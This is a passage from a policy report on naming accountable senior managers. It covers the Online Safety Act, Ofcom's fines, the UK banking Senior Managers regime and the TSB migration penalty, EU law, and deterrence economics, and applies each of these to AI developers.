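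Ofcom's codes on illegal content and on protecting children recommend that a service name a person who is accountable to its most senior governance body, usually the board, for compliance with the safety duties. This person has to explain and justify the company's safety decisions to that body. The code on illegal content recommends this for small services too. Large or riskier services should also write down which senior managers are responsible for what.

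The accountable individual holds a standing post and is responsible for the safety of the service, whereas the manager named under section 103 is named in response to one notice and answers only for information. The accountable individual answers to the company's board and does not face prosecution under the codes. A company could sensibly give both jobs to the same person, who would then risk conviction under section 110 for failing to provide information properly, but not for failing to keep the service safe.

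Unlike Commitment 8, Ofcom's codes recommend naming a particular person, not only a job title. They do not recommend sending the name to Ofcom or publishing it, so outsiders may not know who the person is. If a company has no accountable individual and nothing equivalent, Ofcom can use this as evidence that the company has breached its safety duties, but the company pays any fine.

### Content managers

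The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has a more carefully designed naming duty, but it covers only online content about illegal weapons. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes personal liability for senior managers of platforms that fail to act on such content. Under sections 15 to 19 of the Act, a service can receive a notice requiring it to appoint a "content manager". The Act also covers replacing that person and requires the company to report changes to the information it has given.

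These provisions address two weaknesses of section 103. The company must keep the name current, and it faces a civil penalty simply for failing to comply with the content manager requirements. A determined company could ignore this penalty too, but it would gain less by refusing to name anyone. Although the scheme covers a different subject, a legislator could use the same rules to make AI developers name the person responsible for systemic risk.

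### How Ofcom has used its powers

Ofcom has fined companies for failing to answer its notices, but there is no sign that it has pursued their managers. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of events under the Act, lists six such fines between December 2025 and October 2026. Five of the companies ran pornography sites and were also fined much more for lacking proper age checks.

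| Provider | Fine announced | Fine for the information failure | Fine for lacking age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file-sharing service | December 2025 | £20,000 | None |
| 8579 LLC | February 2026 | £50,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Kick Online Entertainment | By March 2026 | £30,000 | £800,000 |
| Youngtek Solutions | May 2026 | £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Provider of Fapello | July 2026 | £30,000 | £600,000 |
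| Provider of Xgroovy | September 2026 | £30,000 | £700,000 |

Some of these companies also faced daily penalties until they answered. The file-sharing service, for example, owed another £100 a day for up to 60 days, or £6,000 at most. A company with something to hide might choose to pay that rather than answer.

Reed Smith's record for this period does not mention any manager being charged or convicted. The first such case would have attracted a lot of attention, so one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed by December 2026. It is harder to know whether Ofcom has ever required a company to name a manager, because notices and responses are usually confidential.

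Ofcom's notice to 4chan is one of the few that are public. In it, Ofcom asked two questions about revenue and gave 4chan 15 days to answer. Ofcom warned of criminal offences and told the company to have "an appropriate senior manager" sign off the response, but did not use section 103 to demand that manager's name. 4chan did not answer, so Ofcom would not have received a name even if it had demanded one. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to respond.

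Ofcom also sends notices to companies it is not investigating for a particular breach. In April 2026 it asked 30 providers for the records of more than 70 risk assessments, covering 43 services. Companies with offices and staff in Britain have strong reasons to answer, so their managers may never face prosecution under section 110. The lack of prosecutions could mean that the threat works or that nobody takes it seriously, and Ofcom's record doesn't show which.

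Fines have practical advantages over prosecution. Ofcom can impose a fine through its own procedure, whereas a conviction requires a criminal court to be sure of guilt. Many of the companies that ignore Ofcom are also abroad, as are their managers. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and failing to answer a British regulator is not a crime in California. The same problem would arise with American AI developers, unless they named a manager who worked in London.

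### Which AI services does the Act cover?

The Act regulates services by what users can do with them, so the same AI model can be inside it in one product and outside it in another. Osborne Clarke, summarising Ofcom's position, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- people can use it to interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases when it answers;
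- it does not generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training can therefore give a user illegal advice without being a regulated service. If its developer adds web search, the Act's duties for search services apply. Ofcom could then require the developer to name a senior manager, as in the invented case.

The Grok scandal exposed this gap in early 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot created sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom could investigate the social network X because Grok was built into it and users could share the images there. But Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) notes that a chatbot operating independently of a regulated service might be entirely beyond Ofcom's enforcement powers.

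In February 2026, the government promised to close the gap (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*). In March, the House of Lords voted for a tougher approach, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC, 2026, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of "AI services" to commit or facilitate the most serious categories of offence.

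This is a power to make rules later, and the rules still seemed to be pending in October 2026, when Ofcom decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's categories of material harmful to children because, Reed Smith reports, new legislation might deal with it. If ministers bring all chatbots under the existing duties, they could also apply sections 103 and 110 to the companies that run them. Managers at AI developers could then be prosecuted over answers to Ofcom about chatbots that the Act does not yet cover.

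Parliament can accept or reject the ministers' rules but can't amend them (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). An MP who wanted the rules to require developers to name the person responsible for safety testing would have to persuade the ministers to include this or propose a separate law.

Even a full extension of the Act would not regulate model development itself. An "AI service" is an internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and a developer that trains a dangerous model but uses it only internally does not offer one. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, so it would probably remain outside the Act. The Act has some overlap with systemic risk, because its priority offences include terrorism and a chatbot could help someone plan a chemical attack. But the priority offences do not include computer hacking, so the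 Act is a poor fit for cyberattack risk.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes closer to regulating model development than any other provision of British law. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing", including a program, for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years. Directors and managers who consent or connive are also guilty, though neglect is not enough. The section had not come into force by late August 2026. It targets people who build or retrain a model for that purpose, so a developer would not ordinarily commit the offence if criminals later misused its general-purpose model.

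## What have banking and other regulated industries learned from naming responsible managers?

British banking law makes senior managers answer for how they run their part of the business. The Online Safety Act applies a similar "reasonable steps" test much more narrowly, to a company's answers to Ofcom. After ten years, there is good evidence that the banking rules make it clearer who is in charge of what, but much weaker evidence that they prevent failures. Banking regulators now plan to keep the requirement to name managers and drop much of the paperwork that comes with it.

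### How the British regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA tries to keep banks and insurers safe and sound, while the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets. The idea came from a parliamentary commission, which complained in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission argued that no one is held accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

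The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that nobody can take up a "senior management function" until one or both regulators approve them as fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. These functions include chief executive, head of finance and chief risk officer, and some part-time posts, such as chair of the board's risk committee. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw an application before the decision, and they withdrew 98 that year.

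Some duties come with the post. The head of finance, for example, always manages the firm's financial resources. The regulators also publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as the firm's whistleblowing arrangements and its use of outside suppliers, and the firm must assign a senior manager to each one that applies.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm sets out its governance arrangements in a single management responsibilities map. The map makes gaps easier to see, such as the unclear handover between research and product at the invented AI developer.

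A bank must take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information she needs for the job, including details of any breaches her predecessor left unresolved. The predecessor often writes a handover note. These handovers make it harder for a new manager to say that the trouble started before she arrived.

The duty of responsibility gives the documents legal force. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a regulator penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The regulator must prove all three. Parliament originally put the burden on managers to show they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this in 2016.

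A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. They can delegate work, but they have to choose the delegate sensibly and check the result. When the PRA judges whether those steps were reasonable, it can consider the firm's size and complexity.

The certification regime covers staff who rank below the senior managers but could still do serious harm. The firm itself checks these people every year and issues each of them a certificate.

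### How a rule for TSB became Carlos Abarca's task

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. Carlos Abarca, who had run Sabadell's Spanish IT company, SABIS, became TSB's chief information officer. TSB then hired SABIS to build and operate the new system, so Abarca had to supervise his former company.

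The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how a duty of the bank became his:

1. The PRA's outsourcing rules required TSB to supervise its suppliers properly.
2. Compliance with those rules was a prescribed responsibility, so TSB had to give it to a senior manager. TSB split it between two, and Abarca got the relationship with SABIS.
3. His statement of responsibilities also put him in charge of designing and managing the migration.
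4. The firm's map made him accountable for carrying it out effectively.
5. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services.

Many banks would have put someone in charge of a project this large anyway. The regime added documents, written long before anything went wrong, that linked the project to a legal duty and to one man.

### The failed migration

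TSB planned to migrate in November 2017, fell behind, and adopted a new plan with 15 principles for limiting the risk. It soon fell behind that plan too. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that an April migration would make it difficult to run the tests in the planned order.

TSB had other warnings. In an October 2017 report to the board, the chief risk officer raised the concern that TSB still could not see how much risk SABIS's 85 subcontractors posed. Several services that had already moved to the new system, including mobile banking and cash machines, had suffered faults. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could cope with the rest.

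On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four most important subcontractors had not yet confirmed that it was ready. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its alternative of running on a copy of the Lloyds system. Three of the four confirmations came with caveats about outstanding work.

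Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he attested, in one paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The directors had a 972-page memorandum on whether to go ahead, but their papers didn't include SABIS's letter.

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

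The PRA fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million because the bank settled. It then fined Abarca under the conduct rule on reasonable steps. It started with 15% of his income for the tax year before the breach ended and took off 30% because he settled as well:

£777,357 × 15% ≈ £116,600

£116,600 × 70% = £81,620

The PRA penalised Abarca for relying too heavily on SABIS's statements, some of which were expectations rather than facts, without investigating further. It concluded that this was outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. The direct causes of the breakdown were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but the PRA did not penalise him for writing bad software or for failing to predict every fault. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness.

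The TSB case is evidence against the hope that assigning responsibility will prevent disasters. TSB had named its senior managers and had the three lines of defence that AI developers are now being urged to adopt. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the risk team raised concerns, but the bank went ahead with the migration. However, the PRA could establish whose job it was to question SABIS, which the investigators Thompson describes usually cannot do after a failure with many contributors.

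The case also leaves open when a senior manager would be liable for subordinates' misconduct. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board.

### Few cases, but many conversations

Abarca's fine is one of the few public penalties for senior managers under the regime. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A regulator could have punished this personal behaviour without a record of who was responsible for what.

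Investigations are more common. Between January 2016 and December 2020 the PRA opened 26 investigations into individuals, 16 of which were still open at the end of that period. Most of its completed cases concerned older standards. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to Macfarlanes, which expected more fines within two years. An investigation may end without any finding, so these numbers are better evidence of the regulators' interest than of wrongdoing by managers.

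The PRA has responded to the complaint that there have been few cases by saying that it uses the regime mainly for supervision. Its supervisors increasingly write to a bank after a meeting to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. In an internal survey in 2019, around 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

This reply is reasonable, because a manager has a reason to make progress if she knows the regulator will ask about it next quarter. It is also convenient for the PRA, because outsiders, who can count fines, can't observe its conversations with managers. Those conversations probably depend partly on the possibility of a fine.

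### The 2020 evaluation

For its evaluation, the PRA reviewed regulatory data, surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers. It received 120 responses. The survey of firms had two parts, one for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at the firm and one for the staff who ran it day to day, whom the PRA calls the "governance function".

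| Finding | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the industry had changed for the better | Senior managers | 94% |
| Behaviour in the industry had changed for the better | Governance staff | 96% |
| Their own and close colleagues' working practices had improved | Senior managers | 83% |
| The regime had, at least occasionally, made it easier to hold individuals to account | Governance staff | 94% |
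| Handovers had improved | Governance staff | 94% |
| The firm's culture had improved | Governance staff | 71% |
| The industry had become more averse to risk | Governance staff | About half |

A well-chosen sample of 120 can be informative, and a response rate of 86% is high. The sample's size is therefore not the main problem, although Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that it was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates.

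A more important reason for caution is that firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, as the PRA concedes. The respondents were also the people responsible for making the regime work at their firm, so they were unlikely to report that it had been useless. The gap between 94% and 83% is another, minor reason for caution, because it means that some managers saw more improvement in the industry than among their own colleagues.

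The best independent evidence in the evaluation comes from surveys of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. The increase is modest, and the regime may not have caused it, since the mix of firms changed and banks were under pressure to reform anyway.

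The figures on discipline are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, at a time when there were approximately 7,850 senior management functions. The PRA called the numbers modest. Firms had also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had any effect beyond that of the earlier pay rules.

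Governance staff can observe handovers and the allocation of responsibilities, so their answers about those deserve some trust. But the evaluation does not compare banks under the regime with similar banks outside it, and it does not show that banks failed less often or did less harm.

### Slow approvals and too much paper

Firms have complained for years about how long regulators take to decide on senior managers, and they raised it again in the PRA's *Results of the firm feedback survey 2021*. Approval has since become faster. The FCA (2026) reported in April that it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and that the PRA decided 98%. Two months can still be a long time for a firm with a vacancy.

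The complaint about paperwork has held up better. *SMCR*, an article by the banking trade body UK Finance about a survey of its members, reports that managers understood how they could be held accountable, but some thought the regime encouraged people to record their decisions instead of thinking about culture more broadly. A manager who might have to prove that she took reasonable steps will naturally keep a file, and the regulator can't tell from the file alone whether it records careful work or replaces it.

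HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a 2025 consultation, which included more specific complaints. Large firms carried out thousands of annual checks on certified staff, and several respondents regarded the certificate as a formality. Firms also had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations and small changes in reporting lines. Some respondents said the prospect of individual accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

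A minority warned against cutting too much, fearing that without prior regulatory approval, group headquarters would pressure firms into appointing unsuitable people. The worry is fair, because TSB's chief information officer came from its parent company and had run the supplier he was supposed to supervise. But the need for regulatory approval did not prevent his appointment.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

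In July 2025 the government and both regulators set out to halve the burden of the regime. The first changes, which took effect on 24 April 2026, were fairly small. For example, if a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously, it had to obtain the approval within those 12 weeks.

The larger changes are still proposals. The regulators published them on 22 October 2026, and many depend on a bill that the government introduced in May. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the main ones:

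- The regulators would abolish the certification regime.
- Firms would only have to notify the FCA of some senior appointments, such as the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees.
- The FCA would remove two catch-all functions, one of which Abarca held, and firms would reassign those responsibilities to other senior managers.
- Firms would have 18 weeks, rather than 12, to apply for or notify a replacement.

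Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) adds that the proposals would remove nine prescribed responsibilities. Firms would keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer send each revision to the regulators. The FCA estimates that compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the reforms would cut this by about 53%. Abolishing certification, which covers around 139,000 people, would account for £133 million of the saving.

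The PRA would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, but it expects about 43% fewer applications, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June.

After a decade, the regulators want to keep named senior managers, their written responsibilities and their personal liability, which are presumably the parts they value most. But the reforms are part of a government plan for economic growth, so what they remove was not necessarily useless. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) notes that the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk.

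The change to statements and maps could be a mistake. If a regulator has to request the current version instead of receiving every revision, it needs a reason to ask before it can spot an unfilled responsibility. The saving is probably worthwhile for a small insurer but harder to justify for a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy.

### Three provisions in EU law

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of that function is a senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can't be removed without its approval. The company must also give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and the national regulator. Commitment 8 gives the executive who monitors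 risk none of these protections, and it doesn't require companies to send anyone's name to regulators. The fines fall on the company. Google and Meta already have to name such a person for their largest platforms, so Meta would find it hard to argue that a similar rule for its AI models was unworkable.

Article 20 of the NIS2 directive, on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, makes the board responsible for cybersecurity instead of a specialist. Management bodies must approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training, and member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable when the company breaks the rules. This makes it hard for directors to claim that security was a technical matter for somebody else. But the article does not require the company to say which director is responsible, so the problem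 of many hands remains within the board. Because NIS2 is a directive, the kind of liability also depends on national law. Germany, for example, makes managers liable to their own company, which may prefer not to sue them.

Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, the most concrete of the three, requires a manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". The person needs either a relevant degree and a year of experience or four years of experience. They must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents current, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. The company must enter the person's name in an EU database and may not penalise them for doing the job properly. If several people share the role, the company must write down who does what. Small manufacturers can use someone from outside.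 The article doesn't require the person to be senior or give them a veto, so a manufacturer could appoint a well-qualified employee whose advice the chief executive ignores.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Naming people would be much cheaper in AI than in banking. Even if 15 developers, roughly the most that the Code's drafters had in mind, each named five people, a regulator would have 75 statements to read, which one official could do in a week. There would be no equivalent of the yearly certification of 139,000 people, the most expensive part of the British regime to run.

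The small number of posts also has a disadvantage, because managers learn what "reasonable steps" means partly from cases. Banks reported disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times in four and a half years, across about 7,850 functions. At that rate, 75 posts would produce one report in about 30 years. AI executives may commit more misconduct than bankers, or their companies may discipline them more strictly, but a regulator would still have to explain its expectations in guidance rather than wait for precedents.

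Regulatory approval of senior appointments would be difficult to copy for AI developers. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, so a regulator can make its approval of senior appointments a condition of doing business. Neither the EU nor any American state licenses AI developers, so a regulator that objected to a new head of research would have no licence to withhold. Notification would not require a licensing system. A developer could notify the AI Office within a few days of appointing someone, and again when that person left. The Digital Services Act already requires companies to provide names without requiring them to hold a licence, and British regulators are about to replace approval with notification for several posts.

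Close contact between supervisors and banks makes the British regime useful between disasters, and a similar rule for AI developers would be harder to make work without it. PRA supervisors know their banks and can ask a named manager about the same risk repeatedly. The AI Office has a small safety staff and has so far relied mostly on written requests. If nobody there contacts the named managers, naming them would be of little use until after an incident.

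Banking's rules on corporate groups would carry over well to AI. The PRA insisted that TSB had to check its supplier carefully even though both belonged to Sabadell. OpenAI Ireland is in a similar position because it depends on colleagues in San Francisco. An Irish director who accepted a letter promising that the tests would be finished by launch day would repeat Abarca's mistake. British rules can also treat an executive elsewhere in the group who has enough influence over the bank as one of its senior managers. An AI law could do the same for a head of research who holds no post at the company that is legally the provider.

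The reasonable steps test is the most doubtful candidate for use in AI regulation, because AI development has no agreed standard of adequate care. The PRA could compare Abarca's conduct with its outsourcing rules, published guidance that described a similar failure, and TSB's own plan. No comparable rules specify how long to test a model for cyberattack capability or which result should stop a release.

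Some failures would still be easy to judge. If the head of research promised the board ten days of tests, ran four, and reported that testing was complete, a regulator could find that unreasonable without a theory of AI safety, by comparing the report with the company's own Framework and records. Most of Abarca's failings were similar. He treated a forecast as a fact and did not show the board the letter it was based on.

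Now suppose she runs all ten days of tests, reports them accurately, and criminals still use the model to shut down a hospital. To penalise her, the regulator would have to show that a competent executive would have tested for longer or differently. Experts would disagree about that in good faith, and she could reasonably complain that the regulator had set the standard only after seeing the damage.

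## Do personal sanctions deter better than corporate fines?

A personal sanction can deter a manager in cases where a fine on her company would not, but only if she believes that a regulator is reasonably likely to impose it. Convincing managers of this is hard because a regulator usually has to prove more against a person than against a company. Most evidence on whether personal liability reduces misconduct comes from accounting and banking. That evidence is patchy, but it suggests some effect.

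### The arithmetic of deterrence

The usual starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his argument, someone obeys a rule if:

probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Companies complicate this, because managers decide whether to break the rule but shareholders pay the fine.

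Suppose a developer could beat a competitor and gain €500 million by releasing a model before finishing tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks. There is a 20% chance that the European Commission proves a breach and fines the developer €1.5 billion, the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The expected fine is €300 million, so the developer expects to gain €200 million overall and releases the model. At these odds, only a fine above €2.5 billion would deter it, which is more than the AI Act allows.

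The head of product, who makes the decision, expects to gain €5 million from the early release. Suppose the law also allowed her to be banned from senior posts in the industry, which would cost her €30 million in lost earnings. If releasing early carried a 20% chance of a ban, she would expect to lose €6 million, more than she would gain, so she would wait for the tests.

| | Gain from early release | Penalty | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 20% | Penalty deters if its probability exceeds |
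|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | €500 million | €1.5 billion fine | €75 million | €300 million | 33% |
| Manager | €5 million | €30 million ban | €1.5 million | €6 million | 17% |

If the chance of a ban is only 5%, she expects to lose €1.5 million and releases the model. This lower chance may well be more realistic, because a regulator would normally have to prove that the company broke the law and then that she was personally at fault. If it succeeds against the company 20% of the time and can prove her fault in a quarter of those cases, her chance of a ban is 5%.

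The company can also offset the ban's deterrent effect by paying her more. It expects to gain €200 million from the release, so it has reason to raise her bonus from €5 million to €7 million, which is more than the €6 million she expects to lose. A bonus that looked like payment for breaking the law would be damaging evidence against the company in court, but ordinary rewards for meeting a launch date give her the same incentive. A ban therefore works best alongside a fine large enough to make the company prefer to wait too.

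Making punishment more likely probably deters more than making it harsher. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the sentence. His evidence mostly concerns ordinary crime. Executives may calculate more carefully than burglars, but they also tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

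### Why companies can't simply punish their own managers

Corporate fines could deter managers indirectly, because a company facing a large enough fine has reason to discipline them itself. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explained why this can fail even if the company pays for all the harm it causes.

In their example, an employee's carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs him $2,000 and saves $15,000 in expected harm, so he ought to take care. But the worst the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Carelessness saves him $2,000 and raises his expected loss of pay by less than $1,000, so he is better off being careless.

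Now the state adds a $100,000 fine on the employee, which the state can collect but the company could not. Carelessness now costs him about $4,000, so he takes care. The company has to pay him more because he might be fined for an accident that was not his fault, but accidents become rarer and the company's total expected cost falls from $50,000 to $38,000. A company can therefore benefit when the state punishes its employees.

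Polinsky and Shavell thought this problem was common because even top executives seldom had more than a few million dollars, far less than the harm from an oil spill or a chemical explosion. Some AI founders, however, are now worth billions. A founder who owns 10% of the developer in the example bears €150 million of the €1.5 billion fine through her shares, but she also receives €50 million of the gain. At a 20% chance of the fine, she expects to lose €30 million. Adding the ban at the same odds raises her expected loss to €36 million, still less than her gain. The two penalties together are too small to deter her, even though she bears her share of the fine. If she controls the votes, nobody can dismiss her either.

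Corporate liability also deters less when the company is close to failure. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of the economic literature, discusses managers who mislead investors when bankruptcy is likely. These managers have little reason to care what happens to the company after they leave. An AI start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds could be in much the same position, and a fine of 3% of its turnover would hardly change its plans.

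### Evidence from executives' signatures

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best-known modern experiment with personal responsibility in business. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

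Shortly before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Researchers could therefore check whether share prices rose around each certification, as they should have if investors thought a personal signature made accounts more reliable.

Studies conflict on whether investors value CEO certification of financial statements. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, found that investors did not react to certification. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), by Hirtle, studied the 42 bank holding companies ordered to certify and found share-price gains of roughly 0.3% to 0.6% on the day they did so. The difference may arise because banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders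 to check. Neither study measured whether executives behaved better afterwards.

Cohen, Dey and Lys came closer to measuring behaviour in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). They found that after the Act, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting choices and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Managers seem to have switched to a method that was harder to punish. An AI executive who had to sign a statement about test results could similarly order easier tests.

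The improvement in accounting is also hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse.

Prosecutors found the new offence hard to use. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in 2005.

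### Evidence from changes in managers' liability

Other researchers have compared managers with more and less liability. In 2001 Nevada sharply reduced the liability of directors and officers of companies incorporated there. Barzuza and Smith, in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. The weaker liability may not have caused this, because companies choose where to incorporate, and those with something to hide may prefer Nevada.

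A study of nineteenth-century bankers largely avoids this problem. In New England, bank managers could lose their own wealth if the bank failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks whose managers married before these laws with banks whose managers married after them. Managers with protected family wealth borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was greatest where the wife came from a rich family.

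This is good evidence that personal exposure can make managers more careful, because few bankers would have timed their weddings to reduce their liability. However, those managers lost money automatically when the bank failed, without anyone having to investigate them or prove that they were at fault. The study therefore supports making executives bear losses, for example by deferring their pay for several years, at least as well as it supports prosecuting them.

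### The president and the rats

Since *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about mislabelled drugs, US law has allowed courts to convict managers of an offence without proof that they knew about it. The leading case on this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine is *United States v. Park* (1975).

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Inspectors found rats in a warehouse in Baltimore and wrote to him. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the regional manager was investigating and would fix the problem. Inspectors returned two months later and still found evidence of rats. Acme pleaded guilty to storing food in unsanitary conditions. Park argued that he had delegated the matter to reliable people, but the jury convicted him.

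The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under its test, an officer is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing he was powerless to prevent it. Park had reason to doubt the system he was relying on, because he had already received a warning about another Acme warehouse, in Philadelphia.

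The *Park* test makes it easier to convict senior people, since prosecutors don't have to prove that they knew about the violation. But Park was fined only $250, and few chief executives would change anything to avoid a fine that small. Later sentences have been harsher. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company caused a large salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not claim that the DeCosters knew the eggs were contaminated.

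The doctrine applies under certain statutes, mainly those on food, drugs and pollution, and no federal AI law extends it to model developers. If one did, a chief executive who had heard about a shortened cyberattack test in March would find it hard to rely on the same research team's assurances in May.

### An order that follows the executive

The Federal Trade Commission used a milder method against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly. In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers. According to the commission, the company had known about security problems for two years, and Rellas had hired senior staff for other jobs but none to run data security.

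The commission's final order of January 2023 required Drizly to improve its security and delete data it didn't need, but included no fine. The order also binds Rellas personally for ten years. He must see that any later company has a security programme if it collects data on more than 25,000 people and he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security.

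Uber, which had bought Drizly, closed it in 2024. An order against the company alone would have lost most of its purpose, but the order against Rellas still applies to him in his next job. This is an advantage in AI, where founders and senior researchers often leave to start competitors.

Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas because she thought the commission was substituting its own judgment for a chief executive's about how to spend his time. Her concern is reasonable for a company with many urgent problems besides data security, but less persuasive for a developer whose product could help criminals shut down a hospital.

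### Do the objections hold up?

The most practical objection to personal sanctions is that managers may not bear the cost themselves. Kraakman observes that well-funded companies invariably insure their managers or promise to cover their costs. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US listed companies had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets.

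Legislators can limit how far companies and insurers shield managers from personal sanctions. British financial firms, for example, may not pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of their managers. Insurance cannot transfer a prison sentence or a ban to someone else, although the company can compensate a banned executive generously.

Better evidence supports the worry that liability makes managers too cautious. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), Lin, Liu and Manso found that companies affected by these laws spent more on research and produced more influential patents. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010), by Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, reports that after the 2002 Act, American companies took fewer risks than British and Canadian ones.

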